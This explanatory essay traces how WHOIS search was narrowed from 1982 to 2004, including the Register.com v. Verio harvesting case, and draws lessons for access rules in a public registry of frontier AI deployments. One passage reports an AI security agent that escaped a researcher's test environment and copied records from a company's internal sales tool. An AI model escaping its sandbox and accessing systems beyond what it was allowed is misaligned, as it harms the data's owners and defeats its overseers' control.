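# From open WHOIS search to tiered access: what the precedent means for public registries of frontier AI deployments

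## What a registry lets people ask, and what an AI deployment registry would hold

WHOIS is the public directory of who holds internet domain names such as example.com. Elizabeth Feinler and her team at Stanford's Network Information Center created the first version in the early 1970s for the research network that preceded the internet. For much of the 1990s, people could search WHOIS by surname to find everyone listed with that name, by keyword to find every domain containing it, or by administrator to find every domain that person managed. Those searches disappeared from the official service in stages as competing domain sellers and spammers multiplied.

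Whether to keep similar directories of artificial intelligence is now under debate. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models; laws often define the category by the computing power used in training. A deployment is a model at work in a particular product, service or organisation, such as a hospital's appointment line or a bank's fraud desk. If a public registry listed frontier deployments, outsiders could find out who runs a system that affected them and press that operator to answer for it. The same list might also help attackers choose targets, because it would expose part of each operator's attack surface, meaning all the points at which an outsider could try to misuse or break into a system. How far the closing of WHOIS should guide the design of such a registry depends on details that are lost in calling a registry "open", above all the kinds of questions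 people may use it to answer.

### Two invented records

A registry is an official or authoritative database of registered things and those responsible for them. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the company register as a basic example. A firm that registers must name an agent who can accept legal papers, and from then on other people can sue it. Registries for medical devices, chemicals and nuclear material require much more, but they also begin with a named party whom someone can reach.

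Each registered item has a record made up of fields, which are single pieces of information such as a contact address. The two invented records below are for a dentist's website and an AI system at a water company.

| Field | Domain record | AI deployment record |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | lowmarsh-dental.example | D-20417 |
| Holder | Ana Kowalczyk | Marrow Bay Water |
| Supplier | Northgate Names (registrar) | Orrin Labs (developer of the model, Meridian 3) |
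| Contact | Kowalczyk's own email and mobile number | Duty officer's mailbox |
| Purpose | No such field | Reads pump sensors and issues repair orders |
| Permissions | No such field | Can write to the maintenance system; cannot operate pumps |
| In use since | March 2019 | February 2026 |

Kowalczyk is the registrant, the person who holds the domain name, and Northgate Names is the registrar, the company that sold and recorded it. Her record contains almost nothing about what she does with the name, so any harm it does her would come from the fields that identify her and give her address. The risk in the water company's record comes mostly from the purpose, model and permissions fields, which together describe a working part of a water supply. Its contact field lists a shared mailbox, which exposes no individual.

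### Four kinds of query

An exact lookup names one item in full and returns only its record. For a domain, this can take several steps. The user's software finds the server responsible for the domain's ending, sends it the full name, and may get back a partial record that points to the registrar for the rest. The .com registry works this way and leaves out the registrant's organisation, according to *WHOIS Right?* (2024), a study of how well WHOIS answers agree with those of its structured successor, the Registration Data Access Protocol (RDAP). RDAP can give different users different answers. A patient might run an exact lookup to check that the address on a bill belongs to the clinic. A contractor who receives an odd repair order marked D-20417 might run one to find a person at Marrow Bay Water.

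The contractor can do this only because the order carried a number. Alan Wallace's *Every Agent Needs a Name*, published in CircleID in November 2026, describes a case with no such identifier. On October 30, an intruder copied a large batch of records from a sales tool that the login-software company WorkOS uses internally. A week later the company identified the intruder as an AI security agent that had escaped from a researcher's test environment. WorkOS never traced the owner; the researcher read the company's first notice and wrote in. A registry open to exact lookup would not have helped WorkOS, which had no identifier to look up. Exact lookup serves people who already have an identifier, so the case is an argument for making agents carry one.

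A single exact lookup exposes little beyond the contact field, though that field can be enough for a phishing email. But someone could rebuild the database by sending exact lookups for every known or guessable item, which is called enumeration. Anyone who sees the number D-20417 can guess D-20416. At one query a second, a script would copy all the records up to Marrow Bay's in under six hours. The usual defence is a rate limit, a cap on how many queries one user or network address may send in a given time. ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, sets the rules for most domain registries. One of the contracts in its *Generic Top-Level Domain (gTLD) Registry Agreements* commits the operator to detecting excessive queries from one source and throttling or filtering them.

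Wildcard search takes part of a name, or a keyword, and returns every matching record. In the WHOIS protocol, users searched this way by typing a full stop after the opening letters of a name. Kowalczyk might use it to check whether anyone had registered lowmarsh-dental-billing.example to cheat her patients, and a marketer might use it to collect every dentist in the directory. In the deployment registry, a search for "pump" would return Marrow Bay's record and those of any other utilities that use AI in this way. That list would be useful to a safety inspector, but also to an extortion gang that may not have known before the search that Marrow Bay used AI.

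A reverse lookup starts from a person, company or contact and returns everything registered to them. Fraud investigators value it because it leads from one scam site to the scammer's others. It would also reveal if Kowalczyk runs a site for a support group that she has never linked to her practice. In the deployment registry, a reverse lookup on Marrow Bay Water returns all the AI the company has registered, which is the first thing a local journalist would ask for. Unlike domain records, the deployment registry can also be searched by model. If someone publishes a way around Meridian 3's safeguards, a search for every deployment of Meridian 3 returns the organisations exposed that day. A regulator trying to warn those organisations and someone trying to attack them would need the same list equally quickly.

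Official WHOIS services no longer offer the old free searches, but reverse lookup is still available commercially. The software vendor StackOne advertises connections to reverse WHOIS search and historical WHOIS search. Historical records can exist only because somebody kept copies, so if a registry closes a query today, people still have the data they gathered while it was open.

Bulk access is delivery of the whole database, or a large part of it, as a file. Anyone with the file can run all the other queries on their own computer, with no rate limit and no log of their searches. This makes bulk access both the most dangerous form of access and the one research depends on most. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, assembled 8,368 records of government AI covering 72 countries. They did not include China's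 and India's registers as separate sources because, although each had a public lookup page, they found no official release of the data. Citizens could look up entries in these registers, but anyone who wanted to count or compare entries lacked the access to do so.

### Fields, queries and users

A registry can restrict which fields it shows, which queries it accepts and which users it serves. People debating openness often conflate these three restrictions.

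Registries usually restrict a field by redacting it, which means they keep the data but remove or mask the field in their answers. A milder restriction changes what goes into the field. In December 2025, on a web-standards mailing list, Larson (2025) defended a proposed record in which a domain's owner would publish an official contact for AI systems to read. Another participant, Sunray Zak, had objected that this would undo the privacy gains made since WHOIS contacts were visible to all, and would expose administrators to phishing again and perhaps to political pressure. Larson recommended listing a contact form or a role address instead of anyone's personal mailbox. That would solve most of Kowalczyk's problem but wouldn't help Marrow Bay, because its contact field was not the sensitive one.

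A registry can instead leave the record public and limit how people search it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure to govern AI systems, takes this approach. Its registry would identify a legal person responsible for every system, but the public record would be "name-blind", so people could search for a system (exact lookup) but not for the person behind it (reverse lookup).

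The third control is tiered access, which lets different users see different fields or run different kinds of query. Domain registries tried it early. ICANN's *Whois Specification* for .name set out four levels of answer: Summary, Standard, Detailed and Extensive. Only Summary and Standard answers were available without a password, and a Summary answer gave little more than whether a name existed and its registration status.

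A much stricter design comes from China. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a national identity system for AI agents, meaning software that acts semi-autonomously on someone's behalf. Its operators had scheduled the public launch for the third quarter of 2026. The country's domain registry issues each agent an address. One government body knows which agent goes with which coded reference, and the Ministry of Public Security knows which person goes with the reference. Only a legal authority that compels both to disclose their records can link an agent to its owner. The system's architect co-wrote the paper, which acknowledges the design's drawbacks. A state that can compel both bodies can always identify the owner, and a person defrauded by an agent can find out who is responsible only by setting off an official trace. Restricting access by user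 protects operators from strangers, including most people with a grievance against them.

The controls also depend on one another. If a registry masks Kowalczyk's email address in every answer but still accepts reverse lookups by email, anyone who guesses the address can confirm it from a non-empty result and see which domains she holds. Similarly, closing wildcard search achieves little if identifiers run in sequence and nobody enforces a rate limit.

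### Models and deployments

Most proposals for frontier AI registries concern models. McKernon and colleagues, for instance, propose national databases in which developers would register each qualifying model before releasing it. Such a registry would be short, and most of its entries would be famous, so an attacker who used a wildcard search to list every model would learn little more than they could from a newspaper. The sensitive information would be in fields such as the architecture, the training data or the security measures around the model, so it is sensible to restrict access to those fields.

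A deployment registry would be long, because one model can have thousands of deployments, and outsiders would not have heard of most of them. Hardly anyone outside Marrow Bay Water would know that Meridian 3 issues the company's repair orders, even though everyone in the industry would know the model exists. The existence of a record can therefore reveal something new. Even if a registry redacted every field except the operator's name, anyone who could list its contents would learn which operators had deployments, so the choice of permitted queries matters far more for deployments than for models. WHOIS is also a better precedent for deployment registries than for model registries, because it too is a very long list of mostly obscure holders.

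The number of entries in a registry depends on what counts as one deployment, which is not settled. If a vendor builds a booking assistant on Meridian 3 and sells it to 500 clinics, a registry might record one deployment or 500. Das and Guha met the same difficulty in government registers, where a row might stand for a system, a use case or an application. Agents that create other agents make counting harder still. The identifiers in a workshop proposal published by AI Frontiers were meant to suit agents lasting anywhere from 20 milliseconds to 20 years. It seems more practical to register the service and treat short-lived agents as part of it. *Law at the Speed of AI* goes partway toward this by recording a sub-agent's delegated authority under the entry of the agent that created it.

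### What exists in December 2026

No government or company appears to run a public registry of frontier AI deployments, though several existing or planned systems would record some of the same information. The government registers that Das and Guha compared list only deployments by public bodies, and they include simple algorithms as well as frontier models. The European Union's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems with public and non-public parts, according to *AICat* (2025), which proposes a common format for such records. The database selects systems by their use rather than the power of the underlying model.

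On November 10, 2026, New York opened a portal where large frontier developers must register by January 1, 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, not to the thousands of organisations that deploy their models. Frontier safety reports are separate, and Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, treats them as confidential documents for states to share with one another over a secure channel. In Singapore, the government said during a November 4 parliamentary debate on national digital identity infrastructure that it was still developing safeguards and standards for agents, according to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026).

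The technology industry has built its own directories, mainly to help software find agents and tools. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) compares five approaches. One lets anybody read its entries and offers no privacy option, while another separates private directories from public ones. Operators list agents in these directories because they want customers, so the directories are poor evidence of what would happen if a law required a water company to list a system it would rather not disclose.

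Few published works compare WHOIS with AI registries. The closest is *Upgrade or Switch* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025), which examines whether the web's existing infrastructure can support large numbers of AI agents. Raskar and colleagues count WHOIS among that infrastructure's four main layers and find it inadequate for a reason opposite to Zak's. They write that most records have been redacted or hidden behind proxies since European privacy law took effect, and that identity checks rely largely on what registrants say about themselves. They call this "an unacceptable foundation" for agents that must establish trust without a human arbiter. As one remedy, they consider extending RDAP with fields for an agent's capabilities, its trustworthiness and the integrity of its code. They do not discuss who should be able to search the records.

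In *A critical and timely question*, Esther Dyson, ICANN's founding chair from 1998 to 2000, supports a bid to run a new .agent domain ending whose registrants would accept duties of transparency and liability. She would also make liability insurance compulsory. She considers ICANN too laissez-faire to be a model for regulating AI, because it leaves the details of registrants' identity and activity to each registry. She does not discuss WHOIS or its search functions. No published work has come to light on whether the narrowing of WHOIS search is a sound guide to access rules for AI deployments, so the comparison must be original, drawing on the separate histories of domain records and AI disclosure.

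## How Network Solutions narrowed WHOIS search, 1998 to 2000

The first published specification of WHOIS, *NICNAME/WHOIS* (Harrenstien and White, 1982), appeared in March 1982. The server then ran at SRI International, the Californian research institute that housed the Network Information Center. It gave out the full name, postal address, telephone number and network mailbox of people who used the ARPANET research network. Users queried it with a single typed line. "Smith" found everyone with that name, and "ZU..." found every name beginning with those letters. An asterisk before an organisation's name returned its whole membership list, though *NICNAME/WHOIS* warned that a long list would take a long time.

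Three years later, *NICNAME/WHOIS* (Harrenstien, Stahl and Feinler, 1985) added searches by mailbox. Engineers usually cite the two specifications as RFC 812 and RFC 954, from their numbers in the Request for Comments series. "Smith@" found every mailbox with the username Smith, and "@Host" found every mailbox on a given machine. In the 1985 example, a search for "fischer" returned eight people with their mailboxes and telephone numbers. Each record also had a handle, a short unique code, and a second query on one woman's handle gave her office address. Users could run wildcard searches and reverse lookups, and copy an organisation's list of members in one go, without a password.

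This suited the network of the time. SRI ran the service for a military body, the Defense Communications Agency, which asked everyone able to send traffic across the network to register, so the people searching were more or less the people listed. Harrenstien and White described the service as equivalent to the ARPANET's existing directory. They intended its answers for people to read, not for programs to process. It worked much like a staff phone book, and anyone who misused it would usually have had an employer or a system administrator to answer to.

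By the late 1990s the database had a new operator and a different purpose. Donelan (1998) recalled on the North American Network Operators' Group mailing list that SRI had passed it to a contractor called GSI, which passed it to Network Solutions, and doubted that anyone had clear title to it. Under a 1993 agreement with the US government, Network Solutions was the only company that could register names ending in .com, .net and .org until competitors arrived in 1999. Registrations grew from about 100,000 at the start of 1995 to about 7.2 million by July 1999, according to an estimate in the House Judiciary Committee's *Internet Domain Names and Intellectual Property Rights* (2000). Most of the people listed were now customers who had bought a name, and anyone on the internet could search for them.

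### Blocks, missing fields and a cap of ten

Network Solutions first moved to limit WHOIS access for its heaviest users, leaving everyone else's searches unchanged. In *NSI Bulletin 098-010*, Holtzman (1998), the company's senior vice president of engineering, told operators on September 1 that WHOIS queries had roughly doubled every month since June and now made up 40% of its inbound web traffic. He said the company would block some of the "worst offenders" that week, meaning single sites making large numbers of queries, but gave no threshold for a block. The company was also adding memory and processors, and planned to redesign the service.

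The changes of March 1999 affected ordinary users too. On March 10, an operator asked why he could no longer search by the handle of a name server, a machine that tells other computers where to find a domain. Dillon (1999) replied that Network Solutions was changing its services without notice or public consultation. Four days later, Marshall (1999) reported that contacts had now disappeared from WHOIS records, as creation dates already had. The WHOIS server had stopped accepting connections minutes before he wrote. Full records were available again by February 2000 at the latest.

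Over the weekend of March 20, Network Solutions redirected the website of InterNIC, the public registration service, to its own commercial site and moved the WHOIS lookup page. Becky Burr, the responsible Commerce Department official, said "We were not consulted about this", according to InternetNews' *NTIA, ICANN Frown Over NSI's InterNIC Takeover*. The company also closed remote-login access to WHOIS. That had been the last way to reach records during the main service's frequent outages, according to a message that Mauritz (1999) forwarded.

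By March 23, a search returned at most ten records. Sobol (1999), in *more Internic nightmare*, quoted a domain holder's complaint that people who had lost a domain's contact details could no longer list their records to find which contact could authorise a change. Network Solutions soon raised the limit to 50. Slemko (1999), in the same thread, said this happened after he asked how he was supposed to see the record for usa.net. Robb (1999) described the change as a return to an earlier limit, made to calm an angry reaction on another mailing list.

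Slemko wanted only one record, but the server had no working way to search strictly by domain name, so his query presumably matched more than ten records and the cap cut off the one he needed. If a registry has not first built a reliable exact query, a limit on results can break exact lookups as well as restrict wildcard searches.

### The end of name and contact searches

In December 1999 a new server required users to say which field they were searching. Evans (1999) passed on the instructions in *more NSI whois changes*. Users typed "host" to search for a machine, "handle" or an exclamation mark for a handle, and "name" or a leading full stop for a name. A mailbox search needed no keyword, because the @ sign identified it. Much of the 1985 system had survived. Evans said he hadn't noticed any outcry.

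Name searches could still return many records, but no more than 50. In *A question about Whois and the 50 record limit*, Cole (2000) complained on April 21 that his searches stopped with the message "Aborting search 50 records found". He asked if he could fetch the next 50, and offered to search late at night, when the server was less busy. Network Solutions had not answered him when he wrote.

The central .com registry had already lost its contact searches by then. *What happened to whois?* (Brown, 2000) quotes an exchange in which a user found in February 2000 that WHOIS no longer recognised handles, and was told to query Network Solutions' own server instead. A reply to Brown explained that the central registry no longer kept owner and contact information.

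By April 2001, VeriSign had bought Network Solutions, and the registry's published list of searches was much shorter. ICANN's *Revised VeriSign .com Registry Agreement* (2001) lists searches by domain, registrar or name server. Users could still run wildcard searches on domain names, so "mack." would find Mack, Mackall and Mackay. *Whois Search* (2001) shows that the public InterNIC search page offered the same three choices that October.

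| Search | SRI server, 1985 | Network Solutions' server, December 1999 | .com registry, April 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's name | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mailbox | Yes | Yes | No |
| Opening letters | Yes | Not mentioned in the instructions | Domain names only |
| Whole membership list | Yes | Not mentioned in the instructions | No |

No known announcement gives the date when name searches ended on Network Solutions' own server. They were available in December 1999. By March 2003, Clark could no longer get a host's full record there, but that was a different kind of search (*Getting a Host Record*, 2003). Name and contact searches had ended for the .com registry as a whole by February 2000.

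### Spam and server load

The usual explanation is that spammers forced these changes, and there is good evidence that people were harvesting the database. Sobol's anti-spam group received paper mail from companies other than Network Solutions at an address recorded only in the entry for its domain, spamfree.org. In December 1998, Wilson (1998) recalled that someone had planned to sell the database on CDs and wondered whether any had reached the market. Caston (2000), who worked for the internet provider SBC, wrote that many groups had mined the database, including a few major providers. Search Engine Journal reported that Network Solutions' chief executive, Champion Mitchell, later said spammers had "drastically abused" WHOIS.

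Several operators welcomed the 1998 blocks for this reason. Andy Walden, a system administrator, was thrilled because he believed the heaviest users were just spammers. Michael Barrow thought that without controls the load would keep growing until registrants paid higher fees to cover it. When someone suggested publishing the whole database for others to host, another operator objected that "the bad people" could then search it however they liked.

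Holtzman's concern in the bulletin was load, and he had not mentioned spam. Some of the load came from users with purposes other than spam. Derek Balling described a former employer that wanted to show organisations' names in its customers' website statistics, so that a visit from ora.com would appear as one from O'Reilly and Associates. The company asked InterNIC for a way to get the names without using WHOIS. InterNIC refused, so the company looked them up one at a time and stored the answers to avoid repeating queries. When Balling asked whether this was abuse, one operator said it was, because WHOIS did not exist for marketing.

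Network Solutions also refused bulk access to Bicknell (1998), who wanted the data to help internet providers with troubleshooting, even under a confidentiality agreement. He joked that one day he would turn into a "scumbag" and copy the database himself. By refusing such users, the company gave them a reason to send the mass queries it was trying to prevent. A registry of AI deployments could avoid some mass queries by publishing a file of its least sensitive fields for researchers.

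Spam is a poor explanation for some of the other changes. Spammers want addresses, but the December 1999 server still accepted mailbox searches. Creation dates, which are of little use to a spammer, had disappeared months earlier. Harvesters also didn't need broad searches. Verio, a web-hosting company, collected sales leads by looking up newly registered names one by one, according to a summary published by ICANN. The cap on results fits the spam explanation better, because it made each name search less productive for a harvester.

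Speculators, as well as spammers, were suspected of abusing the database. Richard Sexton, a network administrator quoted in *Commerce to NSI* (1999), thought the restrictions were aimed at speculators who exploited weaknesses in the database to reserve names without paying. He believed the Commerce Department was overreacting to a few vocal critics.

### Records split among registrars

Competition among registrars changed WHOIS for reasons largely unrelated to abuse. While Network Solutions was the only registrar, a single database held every .com registrant's contact details. From 1999 each new registrar kept its own customers' details, and the central registry service run by Network Solutions gave only the domain name and the registrar responsible for it. Representative Bob Goodlatte told the House Judiciary Committee in July 1999 that this would make it harder to find people who infringed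 trademarks and copyright.

No single official server could now search all of .com by surname. Each registrar could still offer a surname search of its own customers, but an investigator would have to repeat it at every registrar, and some registrars were uncooperative. Representative Howard Berman said at the same hearing that one of the new registrars, CORE, was making public access very difficult, although its accreditation agreement required a public WHOIS. The Commerce Department wanted the InterNIC site to search all registrars' records together, according to InternetNews' *Network Solutions Put on Alert*. In October 2001, InterNIC's page still sent users to the individual registrar for contact details.

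So even without spam, the split would have ended registry-wide reverse lookup unless someone had built a shared search. AI registries could lose reverse lookup the same way. If each developer kept the records for deployments of its own models, a journalist who wanted to find all of Marrow Bay Water's systems would have to ask every developer.

### The value of a customer list

Network Solutions also had commercial reasons to restrict the data, most clearly the creation date. InternetNews reported, in its account of a July 1999 Commerce Department letter, that the company was reluctant to give competing registrars registration dates because it feared they would "harass" its customers when their domains came up for renewal. Creation dates had disappeared from WHOIS by mid-March, shortly before the first competitors were due to start.

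Network Solutions had for some time planned to make money from its records. In the *NSI Bulletin 098-010* thread, one operator quoted the company's 1997 share prospectus, which mentioned possible directory services and "proper use of the customer data". Anderson (1998), replying to the same bulletin, argued that the company was less worried about abuse than about proprietary control, and that preventing abuse was a good cover for this. Another participant accused the company of already using the database to advertise security certificates by unsolicited email, but a different one said he had never received such a message.

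In July 1999, Network Solutions sent an advertisement headed "NSI e-commerce tips" to the technical contacts listed in WHOIS. It promoted website security services and a partnership with VeriSign, and was at least the second such mailing in recent months, according to InternetNews' *No Escaping Junk E-Mail From Network Solutions* (1999). A spokesman defended the messages and said the company would keep using WHOIS to market its other services. Recipients could ask to be removed from the list, but domain holders could not opt out when they registered. William Walsh, who ran a web-hosting company, objected that he had to give Network Solutions his customers' details and that it might next offer them hosting.

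In August the company announced that it would sell advertisements on the WHOIS page. InternetNews' *Network Solutions To Sell Ads on Whois Page* (1999) reported that it had been running banners there for its own services for about six months. One small web host was delighted to be offered space, then learned that he was on a "banned" list because his firm had applied to join CORE. Paul Merenbloom, an investment analyst, saw nothing improper in the plan. He said that thousands of other sites linked to WHOIS and were free to sell advertisements too.

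While it restricted public WHOIS search, Network Solutions was also building a richer search product. InternetNews' *Network Solutions Under DOJ Fire* describes this Dot Com Directory, in which people could search for companies by name, place and type of business. The company claimed ownership of the database and refused to supply it to rivals. The Justice Department was investigating whether it had broken antitrust law, in an inquiry that had begun almost two years before May 1999, according to InternetNews' *Legal Precedents May Hurt Network Solutions* (1999). The rivals also had a commercial motive for wanting bulk access back, which was to market to the same customers.

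Network Solutions had a lot of money at stake. Registrants paid $70 for two years, and the company's earnings in the first quarter of 1999 were 130% higher than a year before, according to an opening statement in the House Commerce Committee's *Domain Name System Privatization* (1999). Andrew Pincus, the Commerce Department's general counsel, told the House Judiciary Committee that WHOIS had been fully available for many years and that access changed only shortly before competition began. He also objected that the company had made users accept conditions that could prevent them from using WHOIS even to fight piracy. Network Solutions maintained that its agreement with the government gave it rights in the data and that it was complying with the law.

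The timing is circumstantial evidence of a commercial motive, since the load was also growing quickly in those months. But the company's explanation for withholding registration dates is direct evidence of that motive for at least one restriction. The September 1998 blocks, by contrast, targeted heavy users and came with new hardware, so load alone could explain them.

Robert Raisch, a consultant quoted in *Commerce to NSI*, said Network Solutions valued the database because it was "fundamentally their customer list". A register of Meridian 3 deployments kept by Orrin Labs would also be a customer list. Orrin Labs would have a business reason to restrict it even if no attacker ever used it, and could cite security as the reason.

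In November 1999, Network Solutions, ICANN and the Commerce Department signed agreements that included new terms for all registrars, according to a Network Solutions securities filing. The terms allowed registrars to sell bulk access to their customer records, as the privacy group EPIC (2001) noted. Buyers could not use the data for spam, but registrars could choose whether to let customers opt out. PRIVACY Forum later found Network Solutions promoting its registration database for direct marketing. By May 2003, other firms were combining registry and registrar records and licensing them to commercial search services, according to Information Today.

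### A proposal for 250 queries a day

During the arguments of March 1999, Bastin (1999) suggested a compromise. Anyone could use WHOIS after registering for free, with a limit of perhaps 250 queries a day. Users with a good reason could apply for an exemption, and the company would cut off abusers. This was an early proposal for tiered access, though all users would see the same fields and the tiers differed only in how many queries they could send.

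Bastin was replying to Randy Bush, who thought Network Solutions probably already knew who the harvesters were. Bush thought the difficulty was finding an enforceable way to stop them without hurting legitimate users. He pointed to zone files, the lists of all active domain names under a top-level domain. People complained that they now needed a licence to get these files, but Bush preferred licensing to the earlier "old-boys policy", and preferred even that policy to the completely open access that came first.

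Bastin's limit would work much better with exact lookup than with the searches WHOIS still allowed. The database held about five million names, so one account making 250 exact lookups a day would need 20,000 days, or nearly 55 years, to copy everything. If each query were a name search that returned 50 different records, the same account could finish in 400 days. A hundred accounts could finish in four days, and free registration with no identity check would make that many accounts easy to get.

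The exemptions would also require someone to decide which uses were legitimate, and Balling and his critics could not agree on that. Network Solutions does not appear to have adopted the idea, and the instructions for its December 1999 server did not mention registration. According to ICANN, the .name registry later reserved the right to revoke access for people who used its password-free tiers for marketing or spam. Without accounts, it could do little more than block a network address, which a determined harvester could change. Bastin's scheme would at least have let the operator close the harvester's account.

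## Register.com v. Verio: harvesting by exact lookup

Verio, the web-hosting company that gathered sales leads from WHOIS, wanted to reach people within days after they registered a domain, while they were still choosing a host. The old broad searches could not have shown who had registered a name the day before. In late 1999 Verio found a way to identify these new registrants using only exact lookups. It called the operation Project Henhouse and the resulting database the Fox.

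Register.com, one of the new registrars, sued Verio in August 2000. Barbara Jones, the federal judge in New York who heard the case, described the method in *Order Granting Injunction* (2000):

1. Each day Verio downloaded a list of the domain names under .com, .net and .org.
2. A program compared the list with the previous day's and picked out the names that had appeared since.
3. A robot, meaning a program that sends queries automatically, looked up each new name in the central registry's WHOIS to find which registrar had sold it.
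4. The robot sent that registrar one exact lookup per name and stored the registrant's contact details for Verio's sales staff.

Verio got its daily list from the zone files, which contain no contact details. Comparing two days' files also showed roughly when each newly listed name was registered, except for old names that had come back into use. Network Solutions had removed creation dates from WHOIS in early 1999, but anyone who kept the previous day's zone file could still estimate the dates for most newly registered names.

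Others had used the technique before Verio. At a meeting on January 22, 1999, Network Solutions told ICANN and the Commerce Department that outsiders were comparing zone files and then sending it automated WHOIS queries. Some also applied by email for names that had just lapsed, which at the time they could do without paying in advance. Until the meeting, anyone could download the zone files without conditions, according to the brief ICANN (2000) submitted in the Verio case. The meeting led to the zone-file licences that network operators were complaining about that March.

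Verio held two of these licences. On one of them, in May 1999, it gave its purpose as "DNS cacheing", which means keeping a local copy of name-server data so that customers' connections are faster. VeriSign's *Investigation Report* (2001), written at ICANN's request after VeriSign had taken over the central registry, found that Verio downloaded the files once or twice a day, which was within the permitted frequency. Verio broke the agreement by using the files for a different purpose, which nobody could have detected from the download logs. About 530 users had licences by then, of whom about 100 exceeded their frequency limits and a few connected hundreds of times a day. Verio replied that nobody had told it its use was improper, and that it believed many others did the same.

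### Harvesting under a rate limit

ICANN let registrars cap the number of WHOIS queries from any one network address. The time a harvester needs under such a cap is

days needed = N / (q × k)

where N is the number of names to look up, q is the number of queries allowed per address per day, and k is the number of addresses the harvester uses.

Suppose a registrar has 1,000 new names and allows 250 queries a day per address. A harvester with one address needs four days to look them all up, while a harvester with four addresses needs one day. The difference would have mattered to Verio, whose sales director thought the best leads were people who had registered in the previous 24 to 72 hours. If another 1,000 names arrive every day, the harvester with one address falls 750 names further behind each day, while the one with four addresses can keep up.

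Verio considered raising k by IP aliasing, which lets one machine use several addresses and would have disguised where the queries came from. Its internal documents acknowledged that the robot might slow or even overload registrars' databases. Verio also had a separate allowance at each registrar, because each set its own cap. The central registry had no effective cap. VeriSign explained that it had never placed one there because the registry did not itself sell names.

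The zone files made N small by giving harvesters a list of registered names, so that nearly every query found a record. A harvester without a list has to guess, and .com alone has about 209 billion possible eight-letter names. Comparing successive lists reduces N again, from the millions of names in the database to the names added in a single day.

Removing wildcard search therefore protects little when a complete list of names is available elsewhere. It still hinders someone who wants to find every domain held by one person but isn't prepared to copy the whole database first. A registry of AI deployments would have the same weakness if it removed wildcard search but published a research file containing every deployment's identifier. Anyone who compared two editions of the file would also learn which deployments were new.

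VeriSign's proposed remedies dealt mostly with the list. The company warned Verio that further harvesting would end its licences, and recommended clearer contract wording and a fee based on how often users downloaded the files. Verio's *Comments on Proposed Registry Agreement With VeriSign* (2001) opposed revisions to the zone-file agreement.

### Terms of use as an access control

Register.com tried to control how people used the results of WHOIS lookups. Users accept a registry's terms of use in return for data, and those terms can allow some purposes and forbid others, which a rate limit cannot do.

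ICANN's standard contract required registrars to allow any lawful use of WHOIS data except sending mass unsolicited marketing by email or enabling high-volume automated processes directed at the registrar's systems. Register.com's terms originally matched the contract. In April 2000, after months of complaints from customers about Verio, it added a ban on mass marketing by post and telephone. Verio agreed in May to stop using the data for email marketing but kept telephoning into July, arguing that Register.com had no right to forbid the calls.

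Register.com defended the ban with a strained reading of the contract. The email exception covered "mass unsolicited, commercial advertising or solicitations via e-mail". The company argued that "or" separated two activities, so it could prohibit mass advertising through any medium. Verio (2001) noted that this reading would also let registrars prohibit a single email from a shopkeeper asking to buy someone's domain.

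ICANN told the court that Verio's use of zone files to drive automated queries violated ICANN policy and appeared to break the zone-file agreement. It also said that Register.com had broken its contract with ICANN by restricting postal and telephone marketing. But it argued that Verio could not use that breach as a defence, because only ICANN could enforce the contract.

The bulk access terms agreed in November 1999 gave marketers another way to get the data, since registrars had to sell a weekly copy for no more than $10,000 a year. Verio said it had asked Register.com for a copy in January 2000 and was told it could not have the data "at any price". The Register.com manager involved did not remember any such request. *Register.com's Response to Verio's Petition for Termination* (2001) argued that Verio had never wanted a weekly file, because it was too slow for Project Henhouse. An email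 from Eric Eden, who ran the project, supports this. He wrote that testing had consistently shown that the sooner Verio approached new registrants, the more likely it was to sell them hosting. Verio later said weekly data might be enough, provided registrars didn't get a head start in marketing to the same people. Bulk access can replace mass queries for a researcher who can wait a week, but probably not for a company competing to reach new customers first.

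### The injunction and the appeal

On December 8, 2000, Jones ordered Verio to stop its automated queries to Register.com and to stop using the data it already had for marketing by email, post or telephone. This was a preliminary injunction, so she had to decide only whether Register.com was likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. She found for it on four grounds:

- **Contract.** Verio knew the terms and kept sending queries, so it had accepted them. ICANN's contract with Register.com gave Verio no right to ignore them.
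- **Trespass to chattels**, an old claim for interfering with someone's movable property. The robot used server capacity without Register.com's consent.
- **The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act**, a US computer-crime law. Jones held that both the robot and the intention to use the data for marketing made Verio's access unauthorised.
- **Trademark law.** Some of Verio's messages used Register.com's name or suggested a problem with the customer's registration.

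The evidence that the robot had harmed Register.com's computers was weak. The company's technology chief estimated that the robot used 2.3% of system resources, then admitted that he had measured neither the system's capacity nor the robot's share of it. Jones relied instead on the risk that other companies would copy Verio if she allowed the practice. She also found that Register.com's terms did not forbid the robot. They prohibited using the data to enable automated processes, whereas Verio had used an automated process to get the data. The robot became unauthorised because Register.com objected to it, at the latest when the company sued.

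The appeal court upheld the injunction on January 23, 2004, apart from a minor trademark point. Verio had argued that it never agreed to the terms because they appeared only after each answer. Leval (2004), in *Register.com, Inc. v. Verio, Inc.*, compared Verio to a visitor who takes an apple from a roadside stand and sees the price only on the way out. The visitor might not owe anything for the first apple, but could not come back every day and take more for free. Leval also wrote that Jones had found the robot used a "significant portion" of Register.com's capacity, but she had written that it reduced capacity "however slightly".

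A third judge, Fred Parker, drafted an opinion that would have overturned most of the injunction, but he died before the decision. The court published his draft with its ruling. Parker thought WHOIS information belonged to nobody and doubted that Verio had made a contract, but he would have upheld the trespass claim. All three judges therefore accepted that Register.com could stop the robot, but they disagreed about whether it could control what Verio did with the information.

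The terms worked against Verio because it was easy to identify and had money to lose. Its sales staff gave the company's name when they called Register.com's customers. Someone who searched an AI deployment registry for water companies to attack would have no reason to identify themselves, and would hardly be deterred by a breach-of-contract claim.

Terms of use can also serve the registry operator's own interests. Eden had registered a domain with Register.com under his own name. When the company asked whether he wanted his details in its bulk file, he deliberately didn't answer. It left them out, so competitors who bought the file could not have contacted him. According to Verio, Register.com itself kept sending him marketing emails about every two weeks.

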